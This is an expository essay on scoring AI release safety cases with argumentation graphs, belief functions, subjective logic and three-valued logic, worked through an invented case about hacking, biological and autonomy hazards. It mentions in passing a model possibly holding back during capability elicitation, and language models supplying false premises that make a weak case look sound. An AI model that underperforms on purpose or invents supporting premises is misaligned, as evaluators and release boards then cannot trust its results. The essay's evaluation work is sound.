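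Objections can be incomplete too. In an example from Ben-Naim and colleagues, one argument is "it is a bird, so it flies" and the objection is "it is a penguin". The two do not conflict logically as written, but they do once the first argument includes the rule that birds fly, the objection includes the premises that penguins are birds and do not fly, and the objection's claim is strengthened to "it is a bird and does not fly". The paper's six editing steps for such repairs add or remove premises, strengthen or weaken claims, and split or merge arguments. Any added premise must come from a given knowledge base, so the third completion cannot appear if that knowledge base contains nothing about the tools evaluators use.

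Choosing among candidates requires criteria, and Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2024), in *An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding in Weighted Structured Argumentation*, propose seven:

- the premises entail the claim;
- the premises are consistent with each other;
- no premise is superfluous;
- the completion keeps the original premises;
- the completed premises resemble the original ones;
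- the premises have a suitable level of detail;
- the weights stay stable.

Their running example is the argument that Bob is happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and seems to be loved. One completion relies on the premise that researchers are generally happy, and another on the premise that giving and receiving love makes people happy. The criteria help with this example, but the first four do not separate the three completions of E1, which are all valid, consistent, free of superfluous premises and faithful to what the developer stated. The criterion of resemblance to the original might even favour the empty completion, because it adds no new subject matter.

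A better test uses the rest of the graph. *A Logic-Based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (David and Hunter, 2025) treats completing all the arguments in a map as a single optimisation problem, so that the completions fit the attacks and supports people have already identified. If reviewers agree that D is an objection to E1, a completion under which D attacks nothing must be wrong. This would rule out the first two rows of the table. The test works only for objections that somebody has already raised, so it gives little help to the first reviewer of a case.

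### Objections that may or may not hold

Reviewers often have to decide before they know whether an objection is sound. An incomplete argumentation framework represents this uncertainty by dividing the graph into certain and uncertain parts. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, write it as ⟨A, A?, R, R?⟩, where A and R are the arguments and attacks that certainly exist, and A? and R? are those that might. A completion of a framework, unlike a completion of an enthymeme, includes or leaves out each uncertain element. An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in every completion. Accepted here means belonging to the grounded extension, the cautious set defined earlier.

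Dung's framework accepted C earlier without any evidence, because nothing attacked it. The graph can avoid this if each premise comes with the objection that it has no evidence. Call these objections N1, N2 and N3. All three attack C, E1 attacks N1, and E2 attacks N2. Nobody has tested h3, so nothing attacks N3. D attacks E1, and D is uncertain because nobody has investigated it. There are two completions:

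| Argument | If D holds | If D does not hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | Accepted | Accepted | Necessary |
| E1 | Rejected | Accepted | Possible, not necessary |
| C | Rejected | Rejected | Not possible |

The verdict on C is stable, meaning it is the same in every completion. D is also irrelevant to C. An uncertain element is relevant if it decides the verdict under some way of settling all the others. No finding about D can change the verdict on C while N3 stands, so an evaluator should not spend spare time on D alone.

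Now suppose the developer plans E4, a test of long autonomous operation. E4 attacks N3 if the result is good, and drops out of the graph if it is not. E4 is uncertain as well as D, so there are four completions:

| | E4 gives a good result | E4 does not |
|---|---|---|
| D does not hold | C accepted | C rejected |
| D holds | C rejected | C rejected |

C is now possibly accepted, and both uncertain elements have become relevant. Odekerken and colleagues introduced relevance in 2024 for the status of a single argument. Xiong and Zhang extended it to sets of arguments and proved that a verdict is stable exactly when no uncertain element is relevant to it. They also call a step strongly relevant to a stable verdict if every route to that verdict requires it. Accepting C requires both refuting D and getting a good result from E4, so both steps are strongly relevant to acceptance. Neither is strongly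 relevant to rejection, because failure at either step is enough to reject C.

Because of this asymmetry, if checking the elicitation logs takes a day and testing h3 takes a month, the evaluator should check the logs first. If D holds, a good result on h3 cannot save the case, and the developer can use the month to rerun E1 as well.

Finding the relevant elements can take a lot of computation, because n uncertain elements can produce up to 2ⁿ completions. Xiong and Zhang found fast methods for several semantics, but not for the grounded one. Twenty open questions would give about a million completions, which a computer can try one by one. A company reviewing a single safety case is therefore unlikely to have trouble with the computation, and will probably find it harder to write down the open questions.

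The larger limitation is that "possible" covers everything from a remote chance to near certainty. A doubt that one reviewer thinks is 1% likely to be true affects the verdict as much as one that everyone expects to be true. The assessor can recover some of this information by calculating a strength in each completion. C scores 0.745 without D and 0.66 with it, so D doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.65 or 0.75, but it does at 0.7.

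Attacks, like arguments, can be uncertain, often because an argument is an enthymeme, meaning it leaves a premise unstated. Even if everyone agrees that the tools were poor, D attacks E1 only if E1 relies on adequate tools. Mailly points out that a listener who fills in the missing premise wrongly can add mistaken attacks to their own graph. He first treats every attack that involves an enthymeme as open to revision, then exempts those that depend only on its stated part. A reviewer could put the attack from D to E1 in R?, and asking the developer what E1 assumes might settle it quickly.

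### The hazard list as a premise

The most important unstated premise in the example is h4, that no hazard outside the list is serious. Once C becomes ⟨h1 ∧ h2 ∧ h3 ∧ h4, c⟩, the objection about mass persuasion can attack h4.

Stating h4 lowers the developer's score. Without D, under dialectical conjunction:

| Version of the case | Score of C |
|---|---|
| h4 left unstated | 0.745 |
| h4 stated, with no evidence | 0.67 |
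| h4 stated, with an outside review of the list (weight 0.3) | 0.71 |
| h4 stated and attacked by the persuasion objection (weight 0.6) | 0.27 |

A developer who says nothing about completeness gets the highest of these scores, and a newly discovered hazard cannot lower it. A company that compares scores should therefore require every case to include h4 in the same words, so that nobody gains by omitting it.

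In GSN, a writer can mark a premise in this state as undeveloped by putting a small hollow diamond under the goal. This means the writer has stated the goal and deliberately left it without supporting argument or evidence. The diamond distinguishes h3 from an assumption, which the writer asks readers to accept without support. It does not show why the goal is open, whether anyone plans to work on it, or how likely it is to be true. Someone translating the diagram into a graph has to carry the diamond over by hand, for example as N3 with an uncertain E4 if the developer has planned a test. A writer can put a diamond under h4, but not under a goal about persuasion, because the case has no such goal.

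An incomplete framework has the same limitation, because its uncertain elements are only the ones somebody has listed. "Stable" means that none of those listed uncertainties could change the verdict. A reviewer could add an uncertain argument X, "an unlisted hazard makes this release unsafe", that attacks C. C could then not have necessary acceptance until someone ruled X out, and no test can rule out a hazard that nobody has described. X would also apply equally to every safety case, so it cannot help anyone choose between two. Viger gives the possibility that some unconsidered factor might undermine the case as an example of a defeater that is not useful. His example of a useful one is the doubt whether a car's cruise control can cope with wrong sensor readings, which an engineer can check.

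Still, a reviewer should not have to name the missing hazard to doubt the list. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) allows for this. Under the usual complete semantics, of which the grounded extension is the most cautious, a person must accept any argument that is defended against all its attackers, including one with no attackers. The paper's approach lets a person reject an argument if they doubt one of its premises and nothing supports that premise. For example, someone may be told that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. If they suspect that Alex never said it, or that Alex knows nothing about violins, they have no counterargument but can reasonably withhold acceptance until there is evidence. A reviewer can treat h4 in the same way, and the developer then has to support the list rather than wait for someone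 else to find the gap in it.

*SmartGSN*, a 2024 paper on a tool for managing safety cases, quotes a broader definition, under which a defeater is "any knowledge gap that prevents complete or perfect confidence in the assurance case". By that definition, the missing test for h3 and any doubt about h4 are both defeaters. The definition is useful for listing open questions, but using it in a scored graph would bring back the problem of deciding how much weight to give ignorance as an attack.

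### How well people and language models find what is missing

People do not agree reliably on when a premise is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk had five annotators and two validators examine 1,482 tweets about immigration and Covid-19, with at least three annotators per tweet. On whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on the content of the missing premise is harder to measure, and few datasets include a measure of it. In one dataset they review, which has 500 pairs of claims from online debates, the premises that different annotators wrote shared only 32% of their words. This figure overstates the disagreement, because two people can express the same premise in different words, but a reviewer should not assume that colleagues would supply the same missing premise.

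There is also evidence that people challenge a premise less when it is unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk describe an analysis by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly let contestable claims pass when a slogan only implied them, for example that the left would introduce property taxes. When pilot versions stated the same claims openly, people resisted at once. Safety reviewers are expected to be more suspicious than voters, but the result is still a reason to write premises out before the review rather than during it.

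Language models can easily write missing premises, and the experiments show why this has drawbacks as well as benefits. In Feng and Hunter (2026), *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, DeepSeek v3.2 received a premise and a claim and wrote one to three linking steps. A program translated the sentences into logic, and a solver checked whether the claim followed. The table gives the share of 250 correct inferences that the solver confirmed in each of two datasets, one of arguments and one of short stories.

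| Linking premises | Arguments | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 50% |
| The dataset's own premise | 29% | 52% |
| One generated step | 48% | 62% |
| Three generated steps | 56% | 72% |

The generated premises did better than the originals, perhaps partly because the model wrote short sentences aimed directly at the claim, which are easier for the program to match. The same prompt also asked for a second chain from the same premise to a conclusion that contradicted the claim or had no bearing on it, and the model supplied that too. A plausible chain is therefore very weak evidence that the inference is sound.

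In their follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter told the model whether each premise supported or contradicted the claim and asked it for steps that would justify this. The program then had to sort 420 pairs into support, contradiction and neither. It was right 42.6% of the time without generated premises and 55.5% with four steps, compared with 33% for guessing. In one pair, the premise was that landfills smell and the claim was that they are a bad way to handle trash. The model's chain went from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management. Each step sounds reasonable, but the chain would need evidence for the amounts involved, and the model had been told that the premise supported the claim.

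A developer who asks a language model why a low score on E1 shows that the model cannot hack runs the same experiment. The answer will probably be fluent, and it will support the case whether or not the case is sound. Viger illustrates the danger with an invented exchange in which an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The language model replies that the car's infrared sensors make it safe, but the car has none. The model completed a weak argument with a false premise, which an engineer in a hurry might have accepted.

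Choosing between two completions is not reliable either. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, translate both candidates into logic and measure how much conflict arises when the claim has to be true and how much support the claim already has. The translation leaves it uncertain which parts of the premise correspond to which parts of the claim, so their method averages over many possible sets of links. On 444 arguments with two candidate premises each, it scored 54% with ties counted as half right, compared with 50% for guessing. A small inference model that read the plain text scored 70% and also did better on the other four tasks. Only the logical method leaves a record that a reviewer can check step by step. Neither is accurate enough to choose a premise for a safety case without a person checking it. The experiments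 did not use the most capable models of 2026, so current systems may do better, but no one has tested them on safety arguments in this way.

Searching for defeaters is a more promising use of language models. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports initial results on the safety cases of two systems, where language models found defeaters that experts already knew about and feasible ones that the experts had not foreseen. The practitioners in Viger's study adopted about a third of the defeaters a model proposed and found the tool most useful as a check after their own first pass. Working in that order also keeps engineers from anchoring on the model's list.

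A model's mistakes matter more when it fills gaps in an argument than when it proposes defeaters, because an invented premise makes the case look stronger than it is. Completing an argument uncharitably is also a mistake, because it attributes to the developer an assumption they never made, and attacking that assumption is a straw man. The developer should therefore confirm or correct each recovered premise in writing. Until then, the premise can go into the graph with "none" in its evidence column, where reviewers can attack it and it adds nothing to the score. For E1, this means entering *effort* and *tools* as separate premises, so that answering D does not also count as answering the suspicion that the model held back.

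## Reporting ignorance separately from doubt

Calculating a single score means replacing an entry of "none" in the evidence column with a number, usually 0.5, which hides whether anyone has looked for evidence. Suppose one developer has not studied long autonomous operation at all, while another has 18 independent findings, nine for h3 and nine against. Both would put h3 at 0.5, and the product rule would give C 0.36 in both cases.

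If each of the two developers gets one more favourable finding, a common updating rule that starts from even odds raises the probability of h3 to 0.67 for the first developer but only to 0.52 for the second. The first would learn a lot from a small test, while the second has to find out why its findings disagree.

*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) illustrates the difference between ignorance and doubt with two examples. People can be confident that the probability of a coin landing heads is one half. Someone might also put the probability that Oswald killed Kennedy at one half, but with less confidence in that figure.

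### Intervals

The simplest way to show the difference between ignorance and doubt is to let h3 take any value from 0 to 1 and report the range of results for C. If we leave D aside, h1 is 0.9 and h2 is 0.8.

| Evidence on h3 | C, if the premises are independent | C, with no assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Evenly balanced | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

The lower end is the score the strict reviewer would give. The upper end, 0.80, is the best score the case could reach if h3 turned out to be certain, and it equals the probability of h2, the weaker of the two tested premises.

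A wide interval can still settle a decision. If the premises are independent and the company requires 0.75, the case fails whatever a test of h3 finds, so the developer should first improve the evidence on hacking or biological risk. With a threshold of 0.70, the decision is open, and the case passes only if h3 has a probability of at least 0.97. If the company has no reason to assume independence, the interval's upper end is 0.80, which is above both thresholds, so both decisions are open.

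The interval does not show how many premises are untested. With ten premises, eight of them untested, C would still run from 0 to 0.72. A company should therefore report that number next to the interval.

An assessor could also represent ignorance by spreading probability evenly over all the possible values instead of using an interval. Thieyre and colleagues repeat an objection from Peter Walley's work on imprecise probabilities, that an even spread does not stay even when someone transforms the quantity. Let p be the chance that an unattended run ends without harm. An even spread over p gives a 50% chance that p is below 0.5. The chance that two independent runs both end without harm is p², and the same spread gives a 71% chance that p² is below 0.5. The even spread therefore gives an assessor who knows nothing about one run an opinion about two. An interval avoids this, because if p can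 be anything from 0 to 1, so can p².

### Belief functions

There is usually more evidence than there is for h3. E1, for example, gives some information about hacking, though D makes it uncertain how much. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, can represent such partly informative evidence.

An assessor spreads a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Mass on a set with several members supports the answer being somewhere in that set, without favouring any member. For a claim such as h1, the sets are "true", "false" and "true or false". The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it.

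If the assessor reads D's weight as a 60% chance that E1 carries no information about h1, the masses are:

- true: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36;
- false: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04;
- true or false: 0.60.

The belief in h1 is 0.36 and its plausibility is 0.96, so only 0.04 counts against h1. Bloomfield and Rushby's shorter calculation also gave 0.36, but it didn't show the evidence against h1 separately.

Plausibility can also mislead in the other direction. With h3 untested, the upper end for C rises from 0.72 to 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.77 when a reviewer raises D, because a worthless test can no longer count against the model either. A company with a threshold of 0.75 would have rejected the case before the objection but would find it undecided afterwards. The objection widens the interval without improving the case, and the upper end alone does not justify releasing a model.

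Safety engineers have applied belief functions to their diagrams since at least 2008, when Cyra and Górski did so. Later, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* used belief functions to define confidence and a Bayesian network to carry it up the argument. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* proposed a way to formalise and propagate confidence in GSN diagrams. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* represented the link between premises and conclusion as a set of logical expressions, each with its own uncertainty.

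The range for C depends on which of two separate expressions the assessor accepts. The first could be that the release is safe if h1, h2 and h3 hold, and the second that it is unsafe if any of them fails. If the assessor puts mass only on the first, even proof that h3 is false leaves C with a plausibility of 1, which matches the Assurance 2.0 rule that a false premise makes a claim unsupported. If the assessor also accepts the second with certainty, C has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.72, the same range as before.

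Belief functions need a further rule to combine separate evidence about one question, and the best-known, Dempster's rule, can give misleading results. It multiplies the masses, discards every contradictory combination and rescales the rest. Suppose two reviewers judge which hazard is most serious. The first assigns 0.99 to hacking and 0.01 to biological risk, and the second assigns 0.99 to long autonomous operation and 0.01 to biological risk. Their judgments overlap only on biological risk, so the rule makes it certain, although both reviewers thought it very unlikely. This example adapts a well-known one by Lotfi Zadeh. A graph should record such a disagreement as an open question instead of removing it by rescaling.

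*Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* estimated the masses by surveying safety experts, and *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* improved the method for eliciting expert opinions. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* objects that such numbers are often a "naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and proposes a qualitative replacement. The same criticism applies to the 0.6 on D, which turns a reviewer's judgment that an objection is "fairly likely" into a number without any measurement.

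### Uncertain weights in an argument graph

The same idea works for the weights in a QBAF. Thieyre and colleagues wanted to score online debates in which few people vote on each claim, so they replaced each weight with masses on ranges of values between 0 and 1. A safety case with three reviewers also has few opinions on each claim.

In their smallest example, argument b attacks argument a, and the scoring rule is quadratic energy. The masses are:

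| Range | Weight of a | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | – | 0.125 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.29 | – |
| 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The last row represents ignorance. The paper compares three ways of calculating a's strength.

The exact method calculates a range of possible strengths for every pair of ranges for a and b. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its attacker b between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible strength is 0.34, when both are 0.4, and the highest is 0.58, when a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. This range receives a mass of 0.14 × 0.125 = 0.0175. After doing the same for all 16 pairs, the method averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, weighted by mass, which gives a range of about 0.31 to 0.78.

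The baseline, from earlier work by Thieyre, Al-Anaissy and colleagues (2025), first uses averaging to reduce a's weight to the interval from 0.46 to 0.89 and b's to 0.325 to 0.725. It then scores the worst and best combinations, which gives a range of about 0.30 to 0.80.

The approximate method follows the exact one but rounds each range outwards to a fixed grid, here in steps of one fifth, so 0.34 to 0.58 becomes 0.2 to 0.6. Rounding limits the number of different ranges the method carries to the next argument. The approximate method's result is about 0.24 to 0.84.

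These intervals contain averages, so the strength itself could lie outside them. The exact method still assigns a mass of 0.07 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

Thieyre and colleagues judge the two shortcuts by Epistemic Cautiousness, a property that requires the shortcut's interval to contain the exact one. Without it, an interval can suggest more certainty than the inputs justify. They prove that the approximate method always has the property and that the baseline does not. In their counterexample, the upper end should be 0.678, but the baseline gives 0.672. The error is small, but it would matter to a company that relied on the interval as a guarantee.

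They then tested the methods on Kialo, a website for structured debates where people rate claims from 0 to 4. The exact method was feasible for 13,285 of the 377,182 claims, and 1,632 of these were informative enough to distinguish between the methods. The grid again had five parts.

| Scoring rule | Baseline broke Epistemic Cautiousness | Baseline was at least as close to the exact interval as the approximate method |
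|---|---|---|
| QuAD | 11.5% | 92.1% |
| DF-QuAD | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Quadratic energy | 2.4% | 95.5% |
| Exponent-based, base 2 | 12.6% | 33.3% |

The faster method therefore did well in practice except under the exponent-based rule. Thieyre and colleagues suggest that the other rules behave almost linearly in typical debates, so averaging first introduces little error. The baseline was strictly closer in only 7.6% to 13.7% of cases, so the high figures in the last column overstate its advantage. The sample also favours small graphs because the exact method could not handle large ones, whereas a full safety case is large.

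The amount of computation is a serious limit. With weights divided into five parts, the paper's worst-case bound for the exact method is about two million evaluations of the scoring rule for four arguments, and a 31-digit number for 20. The number of evaluations the approximate method needs depends on how many direct supporters and attackers an argument has. A top claim with ten hazards directly beneath it could need up to about 37 trillion. The baseline needs two evaluations per argument. All three methods also require graphs without loops, so none can score the dispute in which D and R attack each other. The exact and approximate methods assume that the weights are independent, which is false when one team ran several of the tests.

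Widening the range of a premise's weight does not correct a graph with the wrong structure. Suppose the modeller adds h3 to the QBAF as a third supporter of C, with all its mass on the range from 0 to 1 to represent total ignorance about the hazard. C then scores between 0.99 and 1.00 under DF-QuAD, and between 0.87 and 0.94 under quadratic energy. Both intervals are high and narrow because a supporter can never lower C's score. If C instead needs all three premises, and its score is the product of theirs, the same ignorance gives an interval from 0 to 0.72. Before trusting any interval from a QBAF, an assessor should check whether the claim needs all its premises.

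### Subjective logic

Subjective logic also separates doubt from ignorance but uses fewer numbers. An opinion about a claim has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability the assessor would use without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability is b + a × u.

Herd and colleagues give a formula for turning evidence into an opinion. With r items for the claim and s against it, the belief is r / (r + s + 2), the disbelief is s / (r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). The two developers from the start of this discussion then look different:

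| Evidence on h3 | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine findings for, nine against | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

People seem to care about the difference between ignorance and doubt. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, analyses Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. Jøsang resolves the conflict by giving red and black the same expected probability of one third, but with no uncertainty for red and an uncertainty of two thirds for black. In his analysis, people prefer the bet with less uncertainty.

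Jøsang's rule for ranking opinions in subjective logic uses uncertainty only to break ties. A claim with a probability of 0.51 and no evidence would rank above a well-tested claim at 0.50, so the rule is a poor one for release decisions. A company should set separate limits on belief and uncertainty.

The May 2026 paper by Herd and colleagues extends subjective logic from single steps to whole assurance arguments. It uses binomial multiplication to combine claims that a conclusion needs jointly, and the corresponding "or" operation to combine alternatives. It uses different forms of fusion for independent and dependent evidence.

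The choice of fusion method matters for E1 and E3, the two hacking tests with the same prompts and tools. If each test gives h1 a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10, fusion for independent sources raises the belief to 0.95 and cuts the uncertainty to 0.05. Averaging fusion, for dependent sources, leaves both figures unchanged. Herd and colleagues admit that assessors often break the independence assumption, for example when several metrics rely on the same dataset, and leave a systematic treatment to future work.

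Each step in their method also includes two opinions about the conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. They set the first to a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the second to complete disbelief. In their worked example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give the top goal a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Complete confidence in all the evidence gives the top goal a belief of 0.86, and complete ignorance leaves it completely uncertain.

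One goal in that example has no evidence in any of the scenarios, but the top goal can still reach 0.86. The goal is one of two independent sources for the same claim, so the missing evidence does not lower the score. Missing evidence would have a much larger effect if it concerned a hazard that the conclusion depends on addressing.

The terms "disbelief" and "uncertainty" are also easy to confuse. When Herd and colleagues vary their confidence in an assumption, they label one case "full uncertainty" but give it a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.

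### Scoring the example with h3 wholly uncertain

Binomial multiplication, the operator that Herd and colleagues use for joint claims, can score C. The inputs (b, d, u) are (0.9, 0.1, 0) for h1, (0.8, 0.2, 0) for h2 and (0, 0, 1) for h3, each with a base rate of 0.5. This leaves out D and the opinions about the step from the premises to C. Three conditions fix the result:

1. C is disbelieved to the extent that some premise is: d = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.28. The rest, b + u, is therefore 0.72.
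2. The base rates multiply: a = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
3. The expected probabilities multiply: b + 0.125 × u = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Solving for b and u gives C a belief of 0.31, a disbelief of 0.28 and an uncertainty of 0.41. The belief should surprise anyone who wanted the method to keep ignorance separate, because C needs h3 and nobody has any evidence for h3. It comes from the base rate. Changing only the base rate of h3 changes everything except the disbelief:

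| Base rate of h3 | Belief in C | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The expected probabilities match those the product rule gave for the same values of h3. The method still relies on a default, under another name, and that default now affects the reported uncertainty too. An optimistic assessor who has tested nothing reports an uncertainty of 0.18, which makes the case look well studied.

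The older conjunction operator in Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* multiplies the beliefs. For every base rate, it gives C a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0.28 and an uncertainty of 0.72, which is equivalent to the interval from 0 to 0.72. Binomial multiplication has a good statistical justification, since it approximates the distribution of a product of uncertain probabilities. But the older operator is the better choice for a safety case because its belief comes only from evidence. If the company also reports an expected probability, it should print the base rate of every untested premise beside it.

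Jøsang would not accept these figures as the firm ends of an interval. He argues that nobody can know the probability of a real event with certainty, so nobody can know bounds on it either. This is a fair objection to the 0.72, which is calculated as if 0.9 and 0.8 were exact, though both depend on an assessor's starting belief and pass mark. The lower end of 0 is safer because it rests only on the absence of evidence for h3.

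The extra numbers also add work, because every step needs two more opinions. Herd and colleagues cite a recent study in which the main obstacle to quantitative methods was the added work, combined with poor guidance on how to create and interpret them.

### Strength of knowledge

Some assurance researchers would rather not put a number on ignorance. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, argue that a number never reveals how someone assigned it, so the quality of the knowledge behind it gets lost on the way up the argument. They mark each claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim at the bottom of the argument counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it meets four criteria:

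- **Direction:** the evidence points consistently one way, and someone has looked for counter-evidence.
- **Interpretation:** the reading of the evidence is uncontroversial.
- **Source:** the source is trustworthy, or an independent party has verified the evidence.
- **Method:** the methods are recognised and the evaluators applied them correctly, or independent experts have approved them.

If the knowledge is weaker, an assessor may still treat the claim as an assumption, as long as somebody can enforce it or can detect when it fails and respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

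The values then move up the argument. A claim that needs all its subclaims is false if any of them is false, and uncertain if any is uncertain and none is false. Under the new rule, a conclusion takes the value of its subclaims only if the justification for the step is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, whatever the values of its subclaims.

Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The developer wants to claim that it does as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person, but has strong evidence only that it matches experts who look at the same photographs. Experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. Nobody has settled that objection, so the top claim is uncertain despite the good test result. The cyber template similarly substitutes capture-the-flag exercises for real attacks.

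In the invented case, h2 is true if E2 meets all four criteria. E1 fails on interpretation while D is open, so h1 is uncertain, and h3 is uncertain because it has no evidence. C is therefore uncertain. If a test showed that h3 was false, C would become false. Under Assurance 2.0, C would be unsupported whether h3 was uncertain or false.

The method still cannot distinguish between the two developers. Nine findings for h3 and nine against fail the criterion on direction, so h3 is uncertain for both. A reader could tell them apart only if the assessor also recorded which criterion failed, which would take one more column and no calculation.

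Hafver and colleagues mention that one could turn their rule into probabilities by using 0.5 for ignorance. The probability of a conclusion is then P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B)), where A is the support from the subclaims and B is the justification. For h1, with 0.9 for the test and 0.4 for the assumption that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, this gives 0.66, the midpoint of the interval from 0.36 to 0.96. They advise against the formula because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. They also say they have not yet tried their method on real cases.

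Their rule for assumptions gives the developer an option that none of the numerical methods provides. Suppose the company cannot test a week of unattended work before release, but can stop every session after an hour and verify that the limit holds. It could then replace h3 with a narrower claim about short sessions, treat the limit as an enforceable assumption, and test the model under it. The case would cover a more restricted product, and the company would have to reopen the case before lifting the limit.

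## What a strength score means and whether it can be trusted

The invented case scores anywhere from 0 to 0.99 on the same two evaluations, depending on the method. Suppose a developer uses one method, gets 0.75 for C and shows that score to the board that decides on release. The board could read it as a 75% probability that the model is safe to release, a way to rank this case against rivals, a measure of how well the case has survived objections, or a prompt for further work. Each reading places different requirements on the method.

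### Four readings of 0.75

A score of 0.75 is a probability only if the inputs are probabilities and the rule combines them as probability theory requires for a claim that needs all its premises. The product rule does this if assessors estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold. Gradual semantics do not, so a DF-QuAD score is not a probability. Even a score from the product rule is only the assessor's degree of belief until someone shows that such scores are calibrated, and AI developers have no record of scored cases to check them against.

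The meaning of a score also depends on how the claim is worded. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can claim with low confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence that the chance of harm above a stated sum is below some percentage. A score of 0.75 would justify different decisions in the two cases.

A true probability would at least say something about events after release. Bloomfield and Rushby show how, for the claim that a system has no fault that could cause a critical failure. If p is the confidence in this claim and f is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use, the probability of n uses without a critical failure is

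p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. Confidence of 0.75 would therefore give at least a 75% chance of never having a critical failure, and about one in four systems released at that score would have a dangerous fault. Their method needs a starting confidence above 0.9 to give useful predictions. For aircraft, they suggest that certification initially needs to cover only about the first six months with a small fleet, and that failure-free flights in that time then justify the next period. An AI company could use the same reasoning to release a model in stages. But the formula assumes that uses are independent, and attempts at misuse are not, because an attacker who finds a working method can share it.

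The second reading fits gradual semantics better, since researchers designed QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, to compare rival options in a debate. The board might compare C with a proposal to release the model with sessions limited to an hour. Both cases would need the same rule, list of hazards and assessors. Even then, the order can depend on the rule. For example, one claim might have a single strong test (0.9) and another three middling ones (0.5 each), with both claims starting at a weight of 0.5. DF-QuAD scores the first claim higher (0.95 to 0.94), while quadratic energy scores the second higher (0.85 to 0.72). A ranking is worth reporting only if it holds under several rules, and the top-ranked option may still be unsafe.

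None of the rules raises a case's score when reviewers attack it and the developer answers them, as a measure of survival would have to. Suppose the developer had a reply R, with a weight of 0.7, that a second team reran the hacking exercises with better tools. Under DF-QuAD, R cuts D from 0.6 to 0.18, and C scores 0.97. If nobody had raised D, C would score 0.99. A case that no reviewer has examined therefore scores higher than one that reviewers attacked and the developer defended well. A company that wants to know how hard people have tried to break its case has to count the objections separately.

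The last reading is the least demanding because it only requires the score to respond sensibly to changes the developer could make. In the example, the product rule meets this requirement because it points to h3, while DF-QuAD fails because it points to the biological test.

### Why a threshold works with only one rule

The table lists C's scores from earlier sections and shows whether the version with D, the open objection to the hacking test, meets a release threshold of 0.75.

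| Method | C without D | C with D | Released at 0.75, with D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.99 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Quadratic energy | 0.87 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Exponent-based, base e | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Exponent-based, base 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | No |
| Dialectical conjunction with DF-QuAD | 0.745 | 0.66 | No |
| Dialectical conjunction with quadratic energy | 0.61 | 0.59 | No |
| Product rule, h3 at 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | No |
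| Sum of doubts, h3 at 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| T-norm rule | 0 | 0 | No |
| Belief functions, nothing known about h3 | 0 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.77 | Undecided |
| Assurance 2.0 logical check | Unsupported | Unsupported | No |

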